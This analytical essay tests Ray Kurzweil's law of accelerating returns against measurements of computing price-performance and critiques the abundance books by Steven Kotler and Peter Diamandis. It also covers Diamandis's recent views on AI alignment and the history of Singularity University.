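# Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and Steven Kotler's technological optimism

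## Kurzweil's law and the record of computing

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of text-recognition software and electronic synthesizers who now works at Google, argues that the pace of technological progress rises exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Steven Kotler, a science journalist, and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, build on it in four books (2012 to 2026), where they argue that fast-improving technologies can meet everyone's basic needs. Kurzweil means the law to cover every technology and biological evolution too, but its mathematics comes from computing, which has the longest and cleanest measurements.

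### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. If a computer performs 1,000 calculations a second and engineers add 1,000 every year, it performs 21,000 a second after twenty years. If they double its speed every year instead, it performs about a billion. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor such as ten, exponential growth appears as a straight line. A line that bends upwards shows growth faster than exponential, and much of the dispute about Kurzweil's law is over whether the line for computing bends.

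The best-known exponential trend in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, saw that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He had only five data points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) traces how the claim changed. Moore first considered the chip with the lowest manufacturing cost per component, and forecast that it would have 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, switched to the most complex chips on the market and expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. He never gave the usually quoted figure of eighteen months, which seems to have come from an Intel colleague who combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds.

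### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated Moore's law as the latest episode of a much older trend. He tracked that trend by price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. He considered transistor counts the wrong measure because engineers also speed up computers in other ways, such as running many operations in parallel or keeping data close to the processor.

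The law rests on two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better machines arrive sooner. In the second, cheaper computing attracts more money, which speeds up the work further. Kurzweil held that the first loop alone gives exponential growth, and that the second makes the exponential rate rise exponentially too, producing double exponential growth.

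Kurzweil agreed that no technique improves forever. He described each one as following an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off near a limit. The larger trend continues because a new method takes over. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gave the vacuum tube as an example. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking tubes until they could no longer hold a vacuum. By then the transistor already had a niche in portable radios, and it spread from there to computers. Kurzweil counted five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and in the 2001 essay he expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits (perhaps of carbon nanotubes) as the successor.

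As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century on a logarithmic chart, and the line bent upwards. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the 1990s.

### The model

The essay backs this up with a small model. Let V be the power of a computer of fixed cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the power available for producing it:

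V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = abW. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀·e^(abt), and V follows it with a constant doubling time. Now let spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well, at rate g. Knowledge then accumulates in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W

The growth rate of W is k·e^(gt), which is itself an exponential. The solution is

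W = W₀·exp[(k/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

with one exponential inside another, as Kurzweil wanted.

The solution printed in the essay is different, and wrong. After simplification it has the form (a^(bt))^(ct). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals a^(bc·t²). It grows faster than an ordinary exponential, but its growth rate climbs in a straight line, which makes it no double exponential. The slip does little damage, because Kurzweil took the forecasts from another formula, fitted to the twentieth-century data, that does have the right shape:

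calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900, about one in 1950, 2.5 billion in 2000 and 5 × 10^16 in 2025. The implied doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2025.

The fitted formula is hard to reconcile with the model behind it. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending on computation. In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, so spending should also have risen only 3.4-fold, or 1.2% a year. Actual spending rose far more, as computing grew from a few census machines to a world industry, so most of the extra spending cannot have produced the acceleration that the model predicts.

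Adam Becker, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the book *More Everything Forever* (2025), reports direct evidence for the same conclusion. Economists at Stanford and MIT found in 2020 that research effort on semiconductors rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. If N stands for research effort, Kurzweil's equation implies that an eighteen-fold rise should make growth eighteen times as fast, but the growth in transistor counts did not speed up. Becker calls this diminishing returns, which seems right for the second feedback loop, because funding did increase but the rising difficulty of the research offset it.

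### The forecast against later measurements

Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing at the time of writing as in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which matches the current doubling time given in the book. The 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same years, twenty times as much. The book also reports a 2.8-billion-fold gain between 1969 and 2016, or one doubling every eighteen months. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil forecast another billion-fold gain within 25 years, which would require a doubling every ten months.

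The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that the performance per dollar of AI chips improved 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Because progress was so uneven and the period was short, the plausible range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Even a doubling every 1.4 years is much slower than the formula's 0.9 years. The same data show a similar rate over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100, from 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

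The table sets these reported doubling times beside the averages that the 2001 formula implies for the same years.

| Period | Reported doubling time (years) | Implied by the 2001 formula (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1950–1966 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1990s | about 1 | 1.3 |
| 1969–2016 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2005–2023 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The formula does well on the data that Kurzweil fitted it to, and it drifts away from everything afterwards.

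The level of computing power per dollar can be checked as well as its growth rate, though the comparison depends on what counts as a calculation. Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the bit width of the numbers involved, and finds 1.4 × 10^12 of them per second per dollar at the end of 2025. For the 8-bit numbers common in AI work, that is about 1.8 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000. The formula gives 5 × 10^16, which is almost 300 times higher. Inflation since 2001 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. Kurzweil also predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy the capacity of a human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. At the end of 2025, it bought about one per cent of that.

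Kurzweil's projections from 2000 onwards, however, assume neural-net calculations, which the essay takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. AI chips do neural-net arithmetic, so the full 300-fold gap seems the fair comparison. The forecast could be divided by 100, shrinking the gap to about three, on the more generous view that Kurzweil had partly analog circuits in mind, which the industry has not adopted on any scale. But the formula already matches conventional machines in 2000, so applying the discount only to later years concedes that growth in between was slower than forecast. Growth from the formula's value for 2000 to the measured value for 2025 amounts to sixteen doublings, or one every 1.6 years.

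Other ways of counting change the rate somewhat, but none brings it close to the formula's. A chip can perform about twice as many operations when it uses numbers half as wide. A plain count of operations treats that as progress while a count of bit-operations does not, which may partly explain why Kurzweil's recent rate is faster than Epoch AI's. Growth is slower when the number format is held fixed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling every 2.1 years for graphics processors (GPUs) built for machine learning, and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Memory capacity and bandwidth took about four years to double, so real programs may gain less than the headline figure. All these series use theoretical peak speeds, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adds that purchase prices leave out electricity and cooling.

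Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten each year. That is far faster than anything in the hardware record, but it reflects both better algorithms and cheaper chips, and it isn't evidence for a formula about calculations per second.

Some defenders of the double exponential think that recent measurements cover too short a period to count against it. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), argues that short series capture a single method, the GPU, on the flattening part of its S-curve, and that a new method could put computing back on the steeper path. The essay predicts that computing will become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times under a steady exponential. At the rate Epoch AI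 measured, the improvement over seven years would be a factor of 16. A new method may still appear, but Kurzweil's figure for 1969 to 2016 spans nearly half a century and several changes of computer design, so the objection about short series does not apply to it, and it also shows slower growth than the formula predicts.

### Total compute

Total compute, meaning all the computation that people install or use, has grown much faster than price-performance, with which it is easily confused. Epoch AI's quarterly figures make it possible to separate the growth due to spending from the growth due to price-performance. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the AI chips it tracks in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, sixteen times as much. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in the same period, so the computing power bought per quarter rose forty-fold. That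 is a little over five doublings, four of which came from spending. Growth has since slowed but is still very fast. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the doubling time for the computing power of newly sold AI chips at about nine months, based on data through the middle of that year.

Kurzweil's second feedback loop predicts this kind of rising expenditure, but it also predicts that the expenditure will make price-performance accelerate. A steep rise in total compute is not evidence of that acceleration. Spending also cannot outgrow the rest of the economy indefinitely, a limit that does not apply to price-performance.

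### Which data, and who chose them

Tuomi disputed the regularity of the trend. In Intel's processors, transistor counts doubled roughly every 22 months during the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Counts then jumped, mainly because Intel began to put memory on the same chip. Tuomi also showed that a few choices about how to date chips can make an irregular trend look regular. For example, 16-kilobit memory chips can be dated to 1976, when they became available, or arguably to 1983, based on sales volume. Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid".

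That goes further than the numbers justify. The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every eighteen months, fails badly. Counting from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, it would have put about 1.4 billion more transistors on the Pentium 4 of 2000 than the 42 million it had. Moore's 1975 version, a doubling every two years, is off by only 10 million after the same 29 years. Kurzweil answered Tuomi in 2003 with a defence of exponential growth in computing, but the best defence was already in his 2001 essay, which measured speed per unit of cost instead of transistor counts. That is a fair answer on Moore's law, but it does not help with acceleration, since none of Tuomi's intervals shows the steady shortening that a double exponential requires.

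The charge that Kurzweil selected his examples is more serious for his wider law than for computing. He also charts milestones from the origin of life to the internet, which get closer together towards the present. Becker objects that people remember less about the more distant past, so a list of memorable events will cluster near the present whether or not progress sped up. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the railway and the germ theory of disease, among others. Kurzweil responds that lists from fifteen different sources show the same pattern, but this defence is weak because fifteen authors looking back from the same moment would share the same bias.

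Computing power can at least be measured, but the choice of machines still matters, and the 49 "famous" ones were not selected by any stated rule. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson extends Kurzweil's chart to the present in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024). He acknowledges that it omits thousands of machines below the frontier, including everything Intel made in the past fifteen years. A chart of record-holders is a legitimate way to show what the best available machine can do, but it is less useful to a buyer of ordinary machines.

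Becker's other objection concerns the stacked S-curves, since nothing guarantees that a successor will arrive on time. The top speed of human travel climbed for more than a century, from trains to cars to aircraft to rockets, and then stopped rising in 1969 with Apollo 10. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon, and the cost per transistor has gone up in the latest generations of chips. Becker infers that the exponential trend is over. That may well be right for the shrinking of transistors, but price-performance has kept improving. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The gains came within the fifth method, as designers moved from general processors to GPUs and then, as Jurvetson describes, to chips specialised for neural networks. Specialisation also has limits, and nobody knows how close they are.

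The data since about 1970 support steady exponential growth in price-performance, doubling about every year and a half, rather than a double exponential. Kurzweil now describes his recent chart, which begins in 1939, as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. The case for acceleration depends on the decades before that, when machines were few and hard to compare. The economist William Nordhaus, whose long-run series appears in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, found a sharp break around the Second World War. That looks more like a one-time increase in the growth rate, when electronics replaced gears and relays, than a rate that keeps rising.

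## How Kotler and Diamandis get from the law to abundance

Kotler and Diamandis do not need a double exponential. Steady growth in price-performance would serve them, provided that it spreads from computing to medicine, food and energy. At its strongest, their case has five steps:

1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially.
2. A technology that becomes digital, so that software can represent and control it, starts to improve at a similar pace.
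3. Such technologies converge, which means that they combine in new products and speed up one another's development.
4. Prices fall until everyone can afford the goods that meet basic needs. This is what the authors call abundance.
5. Most people don't see it coming, because they extend trends in straight lines and pay more attention to threats than to gains.

The first two steps come from Kurzweil (2006), who called Moore's law one example among many and counted the understanding of biology as an information technology. He also supplied half of the last step. In a talk summarised by Long Now (2005), he recalled that sceptics of the fifteen-year Human Genome Project thought in year ten that events had proved them right, because they had mistaken a short stretch of an exponential for a straight line. Kotler and Diamandis added the other half, which draws on psychology. They blame pessimism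 partly on cognitive biases and the mass media, as Publishers Weekly noted in its review of *Abundance*.

Convergence and abundance are also mostly Kotler and Diamandis's additions. Kurzweil had already written in 2005 about overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He makes his own case for rising living standards in *The Singularity is Nearer*, but that book came out twelve years after *Abundance*.

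### The argument across four books

The first book, Diamandis and Kotler's *Abundance*, gives Kurzweil full credit in a chapter called "Ray Kurzweil and the Go-Fast Button". In that chapter, which also appears in the Portuguese edition, *Abundância*, they write that Moore found the trend in chips and Kurzweil found out how widely it applies. They give three of Kurzweil's examples: telephone lines in the United States, yearly internet traffic, and the number of bits of magnetic storage that a dollar buys. Only the last measures price-performance. The other two measure how much people use a technology, which can grow quickly without any fall in price.

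The same chapter uses Kurzweil's acceleration but calls it "Moore's law". Kotler and Diamandis project that an ordinary $1,000 laptop will go from about 10^11 calculations per second to the 10^16 of a human brain in less than fifteen years. That is almost seventeen doublings, which would take twenty-five years at the eighteen months per doubling they give for Moore's law, so the forecast must rest on a faster curve. In 2020 they still expected the average $1,000 laptop to match the brain in 2023, but it did not come close.

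*Bold* (2015) turned the argument into advice for entrepreneurs. Its publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes it as both a manifesto and a manual. It sets out six stages, the "six Ds", through which a technology passes after it becomes digital. Photography is the easiest example:

- **Digitization:** engineers turn pictures into numbers.
- **Deception:** the first digital cameras are so poor that nobody notices them doubling in quality.
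- **Disruption:** digital cameras overtake film and ruin the companies that sell it.
- **Demonetization:** an extra picture costs nothing.
- **Dematerialization:** the separate camera disappears into the phone.
- **Democratization:** almost everyone has one.

*Abundance* contains the arithmetic behind the deceptive stage. A quantity that starts at 0.0001 stays below 1 for thirteen doublings and looks like zero on a chart. Seven doublings later, it has passed 100. This is how people can miss exponential growth, but it also makes the theory hard to test early on, because a technology about to take off looks as flat as one that never will.

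The step from cheap computing to cheap necessities depends mostly on the later stages, which work best for products that consist of information. A camera, for example, can become software. *The "Six Ds of Exponential Development"*, a summary of the book, reports that Kotler and Diamandis concede that this dematerialization "has to end somewhere", because someone still has to pay for the phone. That exception is small for phones, but food and drinking water cannot dematerialize at all, so digital technology can only make them cheaper indirectly, by improving how people produce and deliver them.

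Convergence became the main theme in 2020. In *The Power of Convergence*, the first part of *The Future Is Faster Than You Think*, Diamandis and Kotler (2020) name the law of accelerating returns and credit Kurzweil with discovering that a technology "hops on the back of Moore's Law" once it becomes digital. They call this old news. The new development, they argue, is that separate exponential technologies have begun to overlap. The idea goes back to 2007. According to *Abundance*, Diamandis decided that year that knowing which fields were accelerating was not enough and that someone had to study how they might work together.

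Their main example in 2020 was the flying taxi. A helicopter is loud because of its single large rotor, and dangerous because nothing replaces the rotor if it fails. Many small electric rotors would solve both problems. To build the motors, engineers used machine learning for flight simulations, new materials to keep the parts light, and 3D printing to make those parts. AI then had to adjust a dozen motors within microseconds, using data from sensors that the smartphone industry had made small and cheap. This is convergence in the strict sense, because progress in one field sped up work in another.

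It did less well as a forecast. Jeff Holden, then Uber's product chief, planned to demonstrate an air taxi service in 2020 and have it fully running in Dallas and Los Angeles by 2023. Kotler and Diamandis expected readers to be able to order a flight as easily as a car by about 2027. Uber sold its air taxi division to the aircraft maker Joby Aviation in December 2020, and neither city had the service by 2023. The component technologies had converged well enough for test flights, but a transport service also needs certified aircraft, places to land and a price that passengers will pay.

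Kurzweil endorsed the book, and Diamandis and Kotler quote him on its web page as saying that "acceleration and convergence" would reshape every industry within a decade. He also endorsed their next book, *We Are as Gods*, but its opening chapter credits his main idea to Gordon Moore. Diamandis and Kotler (2026) write there that Moore "really" noticed a "piggyback ride", in which any technology that becomes digital climbs onto Moore's law. Moore's observation was about the components on a chip. Diamandis and Kotler had credited the wider claim to Kurzweil in 2012 and 2020, but in this chapter they mention him only as the author of a joke about how people keep renaming AI.

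The claim has also grown stronger. In 2012 Kotler and Diamandis wrote that dozens of technologies followed a pattern of exponential growth, which allows for some doubling much more slowly than others. By 2020 they were listing technologies that accelerate at the rate of Moore's law. In the 2026 version, every doubling in computing power leads to a doubling in the capability of the technology that relies on it.

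### The retinal implant

*We Are as Gods* opens with a medical example. PRIMA, made by the American company Science Corporation, is a two-millimetre chip that surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and a projector sends it to the chip as near-infrared light. The chip's 378 light-powered pixels stimulate the surviving nerve cells. Kotler and Diamandis say that four accelerating technologies converge in the device: computing, artificial intelligence, nano-fabricated electronics and materials science.

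Their account of the trial is more favourable than the published results. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz and colleagues, 2025) reports the main findings. Retinal Physician's *PRIMA Implant Shows Clinical Potential* adds details from Nitish Mehta, an independent ophthalmologist, and Frank Brodie, the company's medical director for vision.

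| | In *We Are as Gods* | In the published trial and the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 38 received the implant, 32 took the test after a year |
| Who improved | all 32 | 26 of the 32, by at least ten letters on the eye chart |
| Average gain | 23 letters | 25.5 letters |
| Average final acuity | 20/160 | about 20/400 |
| Length of surgery | about 80 minutes | about two and a half hours |
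| Serious adverse events | none mentioned | 26, in 19 people |

The average gain is, if anything, slightly larger than Kotler and Diamandis claim, but they wrongly present it as something every participant achieved. They also leave out the six people who missed the final test, three of whom had died, and the complications, most of which came soon after surgery and resolved within two months.

The two figures for final acuity probably differ because of the glasses' zoom. A gain of 25 letters from the authors' starting point of 20/450 gives about 20/140, close to their figure. But the spacing of the chip's pixels allows only 20/400, and participants read smaller print by enlarging it. Without zoom, the average result is worse than 20/200, the American threshold for legal blindness. PRIMA also doesn't cure the disease, and the damaged area grew more in treated eyes than in the untreated ones.

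Even so, PRIMA is a real advance. Argus II, an earlier implant for a different eye disease, let users see flashes of light but not letters. With PRIMA, 84% of participants reported using the device to read at home.

But PRIMA is weak evidence that medicine now advances with Moore's law. It has about six times as many points of stimulation as Argus II, which had 60 electrodes, and that is fewer than three doublings. Sharpness also improves more slowly than the pixel count, because making the image twice as sharp requires pixels half as wide, and therefore four times as many on the same area. If engineers doubled the number of pixels every two years, acuity would double every four. The implant also didn't keep pace with computing during its development. A photograph published by the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine shows José-Alain Sahel, who co-led the trial, with a PRIMA implant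 in 2018, and the results came out in 2025. Over those seven years, the performance per dollar of AI chips rose perhaps seventeen-fold, while PRIMA went through a clinical trial. Science Corporation is working on sharper versions, which will need trials of their own.

PRIMA supports convergence only in the modest sense that the device combines several technologies. It could not exist without cheap cameras and precise chip-making, but the contribution of AI is harder to see. NZ Optics mentions "AI processing" in the system, but Brodie attributes the reading gains to brightness control and zoom. Nothing in the trial suggests that the four technologies sped one another up, which is what Kotler and Diamandis mean when they write that converging exponentials accelerate acceleration itself. The flying taxi's motors would have been a better example of that effect.

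### Tenfold growth, but in what?

Kotler and Diamandis are also imprecise about the quantity their whole argument depends on. On one page of *We Are as Gods* they present Moore's law as a price-performance curve. On the next they write that this "quaint, yearly doubling" became tenfold annual growth between 2012 and 2022, and is now "surging toward one-hundred-fold gains".

Tenfold growth every year for a decade makes a factor of ten billion. Price-performance grew far more slowly. Kurzweil reports an 11,200-fold gain from 2005 to 2023, which would have taken about four years at that rate. The claim fits much better if it refers to the amount of computation that companies use to train their largest AI models. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that this amount had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year, although Epoch AI's later estimates put the long-run rate at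 four- to fivefold a year. The causes that Kotler and Diamandis list also fit this reading better. They name GPUs, growing data and breakthroughs in generative AI, but only GPUs make computation cheaper, while the other two give companies a reason to buy more of it.

So Kotler and Diamandis switch from price-performance to total compute between one page and the next. The change matters because abundance depends on falling prices, and spending more on chips does not by itself make a calculation cheaper. Kotler and Diamandis could have made a sounder claim from the five- to tenfold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found in the price of AI performance, which is close to the rate Kotler and Diamandis wanted. However, that fall applies only to the services of AI models, not to computing in general.

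*Abundance* says the "price-performance" of the first iPhone, from 2007, was 150,000 times better than that of a portable computer from 1982. The book calculates this by multiplying a 150-fold gain in speed by a tenfold fall in price and a hundredfold fall in weight. Without the weight, the gain is 1,500-fold, or one doubling every 2.4 years.

Kotler and Diamandis are no more careful about what they predicted. In 2026 they write that *Abundance* examined ten technologies on exponential curves, and that these have since delivered what the book promised. That list does not match the eight fields they set out in 2012. *The Future Is Much Better Than You Think*, a review by Brugh (2012), also records those eight fields.

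| Technology | Core field in *Abundance* (2012) | In the 2020 list | In the 2026 account of *Abundance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, robotics, biotechnology, networks, sensors | yes | yes | yes |
| Computing | yes | as quantum computing | yes |
| 3D printing | as digital manufacturing | yes | yes |
| Nanotechnology and new materials | yes | yes | no |
| Medicine | yes | no | no |
| Augmented and virtual reality | no | yes | yes |
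| Blockchain | no | yes | yes |

This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to improve the record. Blockchain has done little for anyone's basic needs, so adding it hardly makes the forecast look better, and Kotler and Diamandis seem to have mistaken their 2020 list for the older one. Still, readers can only judge a forecast by the version published at the time, so a judgment of *Abundance* also has to include nanotechnology, which the new list leaves out.

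### Cheap intelligence and its risks

*Technology Solved Scarcity*, Kotler and Diamandis's own summary of the 2026 book, concludes that if prices fall for whatever becomes digital, they should fall for intelligence too. In their account, expertise was scarce because it took decades to acquire, and that scarcity shaped careers and institutions. Now reasoning, design, translation and research are becoming available on demand, like electricity, so one person can do what once required a team. They expect machines to eliminate "low-leverage work" and leave people with taste, ethics, judgment and a sense of direction. They group these as discernment, which they call the new scarce resource.

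The economic half of this is sound, since when one input becomes cheap, whatever people must combine with it tends to gain in value. But Kotler and Diamandis give no reason why discernment should stay scarce. Their own second step implies that anything software can represent will improve exponentially, and AI developers are trying to build judgment into their models. To argue that discernment is an exception, they would have to explain what prevents it from becoming digital, and that explanation would also limit the rest of their argument.

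Kotler and Diamandis have always acknowledged the dangers of exponential technologies. *Abundance* had an appendix called "Dangers of the Exponentials", and by 2026 the subject had grown into a full chapter, "The Dark Side of Abundance". In their summary, abundant communication has polarised people and damaged their attention, abundant energy has produced abundant carbon, and AI and robots have raised fears of mass unemployment. They treat these problems as side effects of success and propose better mental habits and more cooperation as remedies. Kirkus Reviews found the question of who will control these technologies "conspicuously absent" from the book.

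Kotler has said little of his own about AI risk, and hardly anything about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The page for the 2026 book on his website includes the warning "Intelligence without wisdom leads to extinction", but no explanation of how that would happen. He discussed AI with Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, in a 2025 episode of Diamandis's Moonshots Podcast, where the speakers disagreed about whether the technology is overhyped. In interviews he mostly talks about psychology. Danaylov (2026), in *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods*, credits him with the view that abundance without purpose is a different kind of crisis. The neuroscientist David Eagleman interviewed him in August 2026 and listed their topics as curiosity, the need for friction in life, and what happens to a brain when machines do its thinking.

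Writing without Kotler, Diamandis has been far more specific. In *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (Diamandis, 2026), he argued on 30 November 2026 that the next eighteen months will probably shape the century and that AI developers should put alignment "ahead of everything else". He wants them to publish the objective they train their systems to pursue, and he proposes that it be to give everyone on Earth food, water, energy, health care and education, which is close to how his books define abundance. He also wants every leading company to report each quarter how much of its computing power goes to alignment research, and independent evaluators to score all frontier models (the most capable ones) on a single alignment benchmark.

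The essay also supports pacing the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive had called for this policy two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). Diamandis prefers to "pace progress deliberately rather than slam on the brakes", and backs two methods. In the first, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all companies would track the same measure of how well their models predict text, and would agree not to pass certain values until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. In the second, from Elon Musk, competitors would test each other's models before release.

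Much of the essay answers the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who doubts that humans can keep control of a superintelligence and expects abundance to go either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis replies that an AI in need of energy would have strong reasons to help build fusion plants and solar power in space, which would lower costs for people too. This argument gives AI and humans a reason to produce more energy, but not to share it. Diamandis partly concedes this when he adds that humans must write the AI's objectives.

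Diamandis also thinks that Harari's framing of the problem increases fear, and that fear makes people plan badly. This repeats the fifth step of the argument, but he overstates it here. He writes that people give ten times more attention to negative news than to positive, without giving a source. The research that he and Kotler cite in their summary found much smaller effects. Social media users were twice as likely to click on negative news, and each negative word in a headline raised the click-through rate by two to three per cent. A bias towards bad news may explain why people worry about AI, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, and Diamandis himself takes the danger seriously enough to want developers to slow down.

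Diamandis now treats the speed of progress as something that a few companies and governments can choose. This is hard to reconcile with the first book, *Abundance*, in which he and Kotler described the growth of information technology as independent of world events. They pointed out that computing speed had kept rising through world wars and depressions. If AI progress were also independent of world events, nobody could control its pace.

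## Singularity University and XPRIZE

Diamandis connects Kurzweil and Kotler. He founded XPRIZE in 1994 and started Singularity University with Kurzweil in 2008. By the summer of 2011 he was working on the book that became *Abundance*, which he wrote with Kotler.

### How the three men came together

Diamandis wanted to go to space and had lost patience with governments. In a 2022 interview with LEADERS magazine, he said he had waited twenty years for a compelling American programme to follow Apollo. Then he read *The Spirit of St. Louis*, Charles Lindbergh's account of flying the Atlantic in 1927, and learned how much prizes had helped early aviation. He called his own competition the X Prize, using X as a placeholder for the name of a sponsor he had yet to find, and the search took so long that the X became permanent.

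Diamandis also got the idea for Singularity University from a book, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote the university's name in the margin while reading it and later proposed the idea to Kurzweil over dinner. He calls the university and XPRIZE "two sides of the same coin" because both direct talented people towards the world's biggest problems.

Kotler came to the partnership from journalism. His articles had appeared in more than 60 publications, including *Wired* and *Popular Science*, by the time he was interviewed about the new book in *Steven Kotler on Abundance* (Danaylov, 2012). The previous summer, according to *Peter Diamandis* (Danaylov, 2011), Diamandis was promoting the university, the unfinished book, and a personal project to improve the lives of a billion people within ten years.

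The book and the university share much of their content. Brugh noted in 2012 that the fields covered in *Abundance* are those of the university's curriculum. A NASA press release (2009) listed the ten subjects the university taught when it opened. Five of them cover all of the book's eight technologies except digital manufacturing. Another subject, policy, law and ethics, has no counterpart among the book's eight fields. Kurzweil, the university's first chancellor, appears in one chapter title of *Abundance*, and the next chapter is called "The Singularity Is Nearer", a title Kurzweil later used for his own book.

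The three men also promote one another's work. Kurzweil praises *We Are as Gods* in its opening pages, as does Anousheh Ansari, XPRIZE's chief executive, whose family sponsored the first prize. She writes that Diamandis and Kotler capture "the same spirit that drives every XPRIZE". Diamandis endorsed Kurzweil's 2024 book and called him "the greatest oracle of our digital age". These endorsements show that the men agree, but they are not independent reviews.

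### From summer school to company

Singularity University, which was never a university in the usual sense, began in June 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It rented space there for a nine-week summer programme for graduates and short courses for executives. The first class had about 40 students, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, which quotes Kurzweil's hope of applying exponentially growing technologies to health and poverty. NASA first named the director of Ames as a founder, then clarified that its staff had only given advice and had no financial interest.

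In 2013 the founders' non-profit became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. *Singularity Group*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that Diamandis founded Abundance360 in the same year. This invitation-only programme for people interested in exponential technologies and longer lives is now part of Singularity. In 2018 the company announced a $32 million investment round, and some of its faculty complained that year about its focus on profit.

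That February, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published an article about past accusations against people at the university and the loss of funding from Google. Rob Nail, the chief executive, replied in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018) that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation and people who had since left. He said that outside audits had repeatedly found the company's employment practices compliant. He also wrote that Google had reduced its support for the summer programme because the university had already decided to postpone and redesign it, and that the postponement had also led to fourteen job losses.

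Nail's explanation about Google is plausible, but his distinction between the old and new organisations is weaker because he had run both. He left in November 2019 after eight years in charge. Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* reported his departure and repeated the earlier allegations. A former student said that an astronaut who taught there had assaulted her in 2013, and several executives faced accusations of theft or fraud. Many alumni, though, credited the programmes with widening their thinking. The company cut 62 jobs in January 2020, according to the official notice in LayoffTracker's *Singularity Education Group layoffs in 2020*. Kurzweil and Diamandis told the faculty that they were more dedicated to Singularity than ever.

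The graduate programme was once free to students, but by 2019 it cost $30,000 for six weeks of teaching in person and a year of online networking. In 2026 Singularity University describes itself as executive education. *The Singularity Executive Program* offers five days in Mountain View for $15,900, excluding travel and lodging, to at most 120 leaders at a time.

The company still uses the law of accelerating returns to sell these courses. Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* opens with the claim that the next hundred years will hold 20,000 years of technological change, because "Ray Kurzweil did the math". The figure comes from his 2001 essay, which assumes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and eventually 1,024 times the starting rate add up to about 20,000 years of progress at that starting rate. The sum is right, but nobody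 can test the assumption because progress as a whole has no unit of measurement. The company also misreads the result when it compares 20,000 years with twice the time from the birth of agriculture to the internet, because that comparison assumes early farmers invented things at today's pace.

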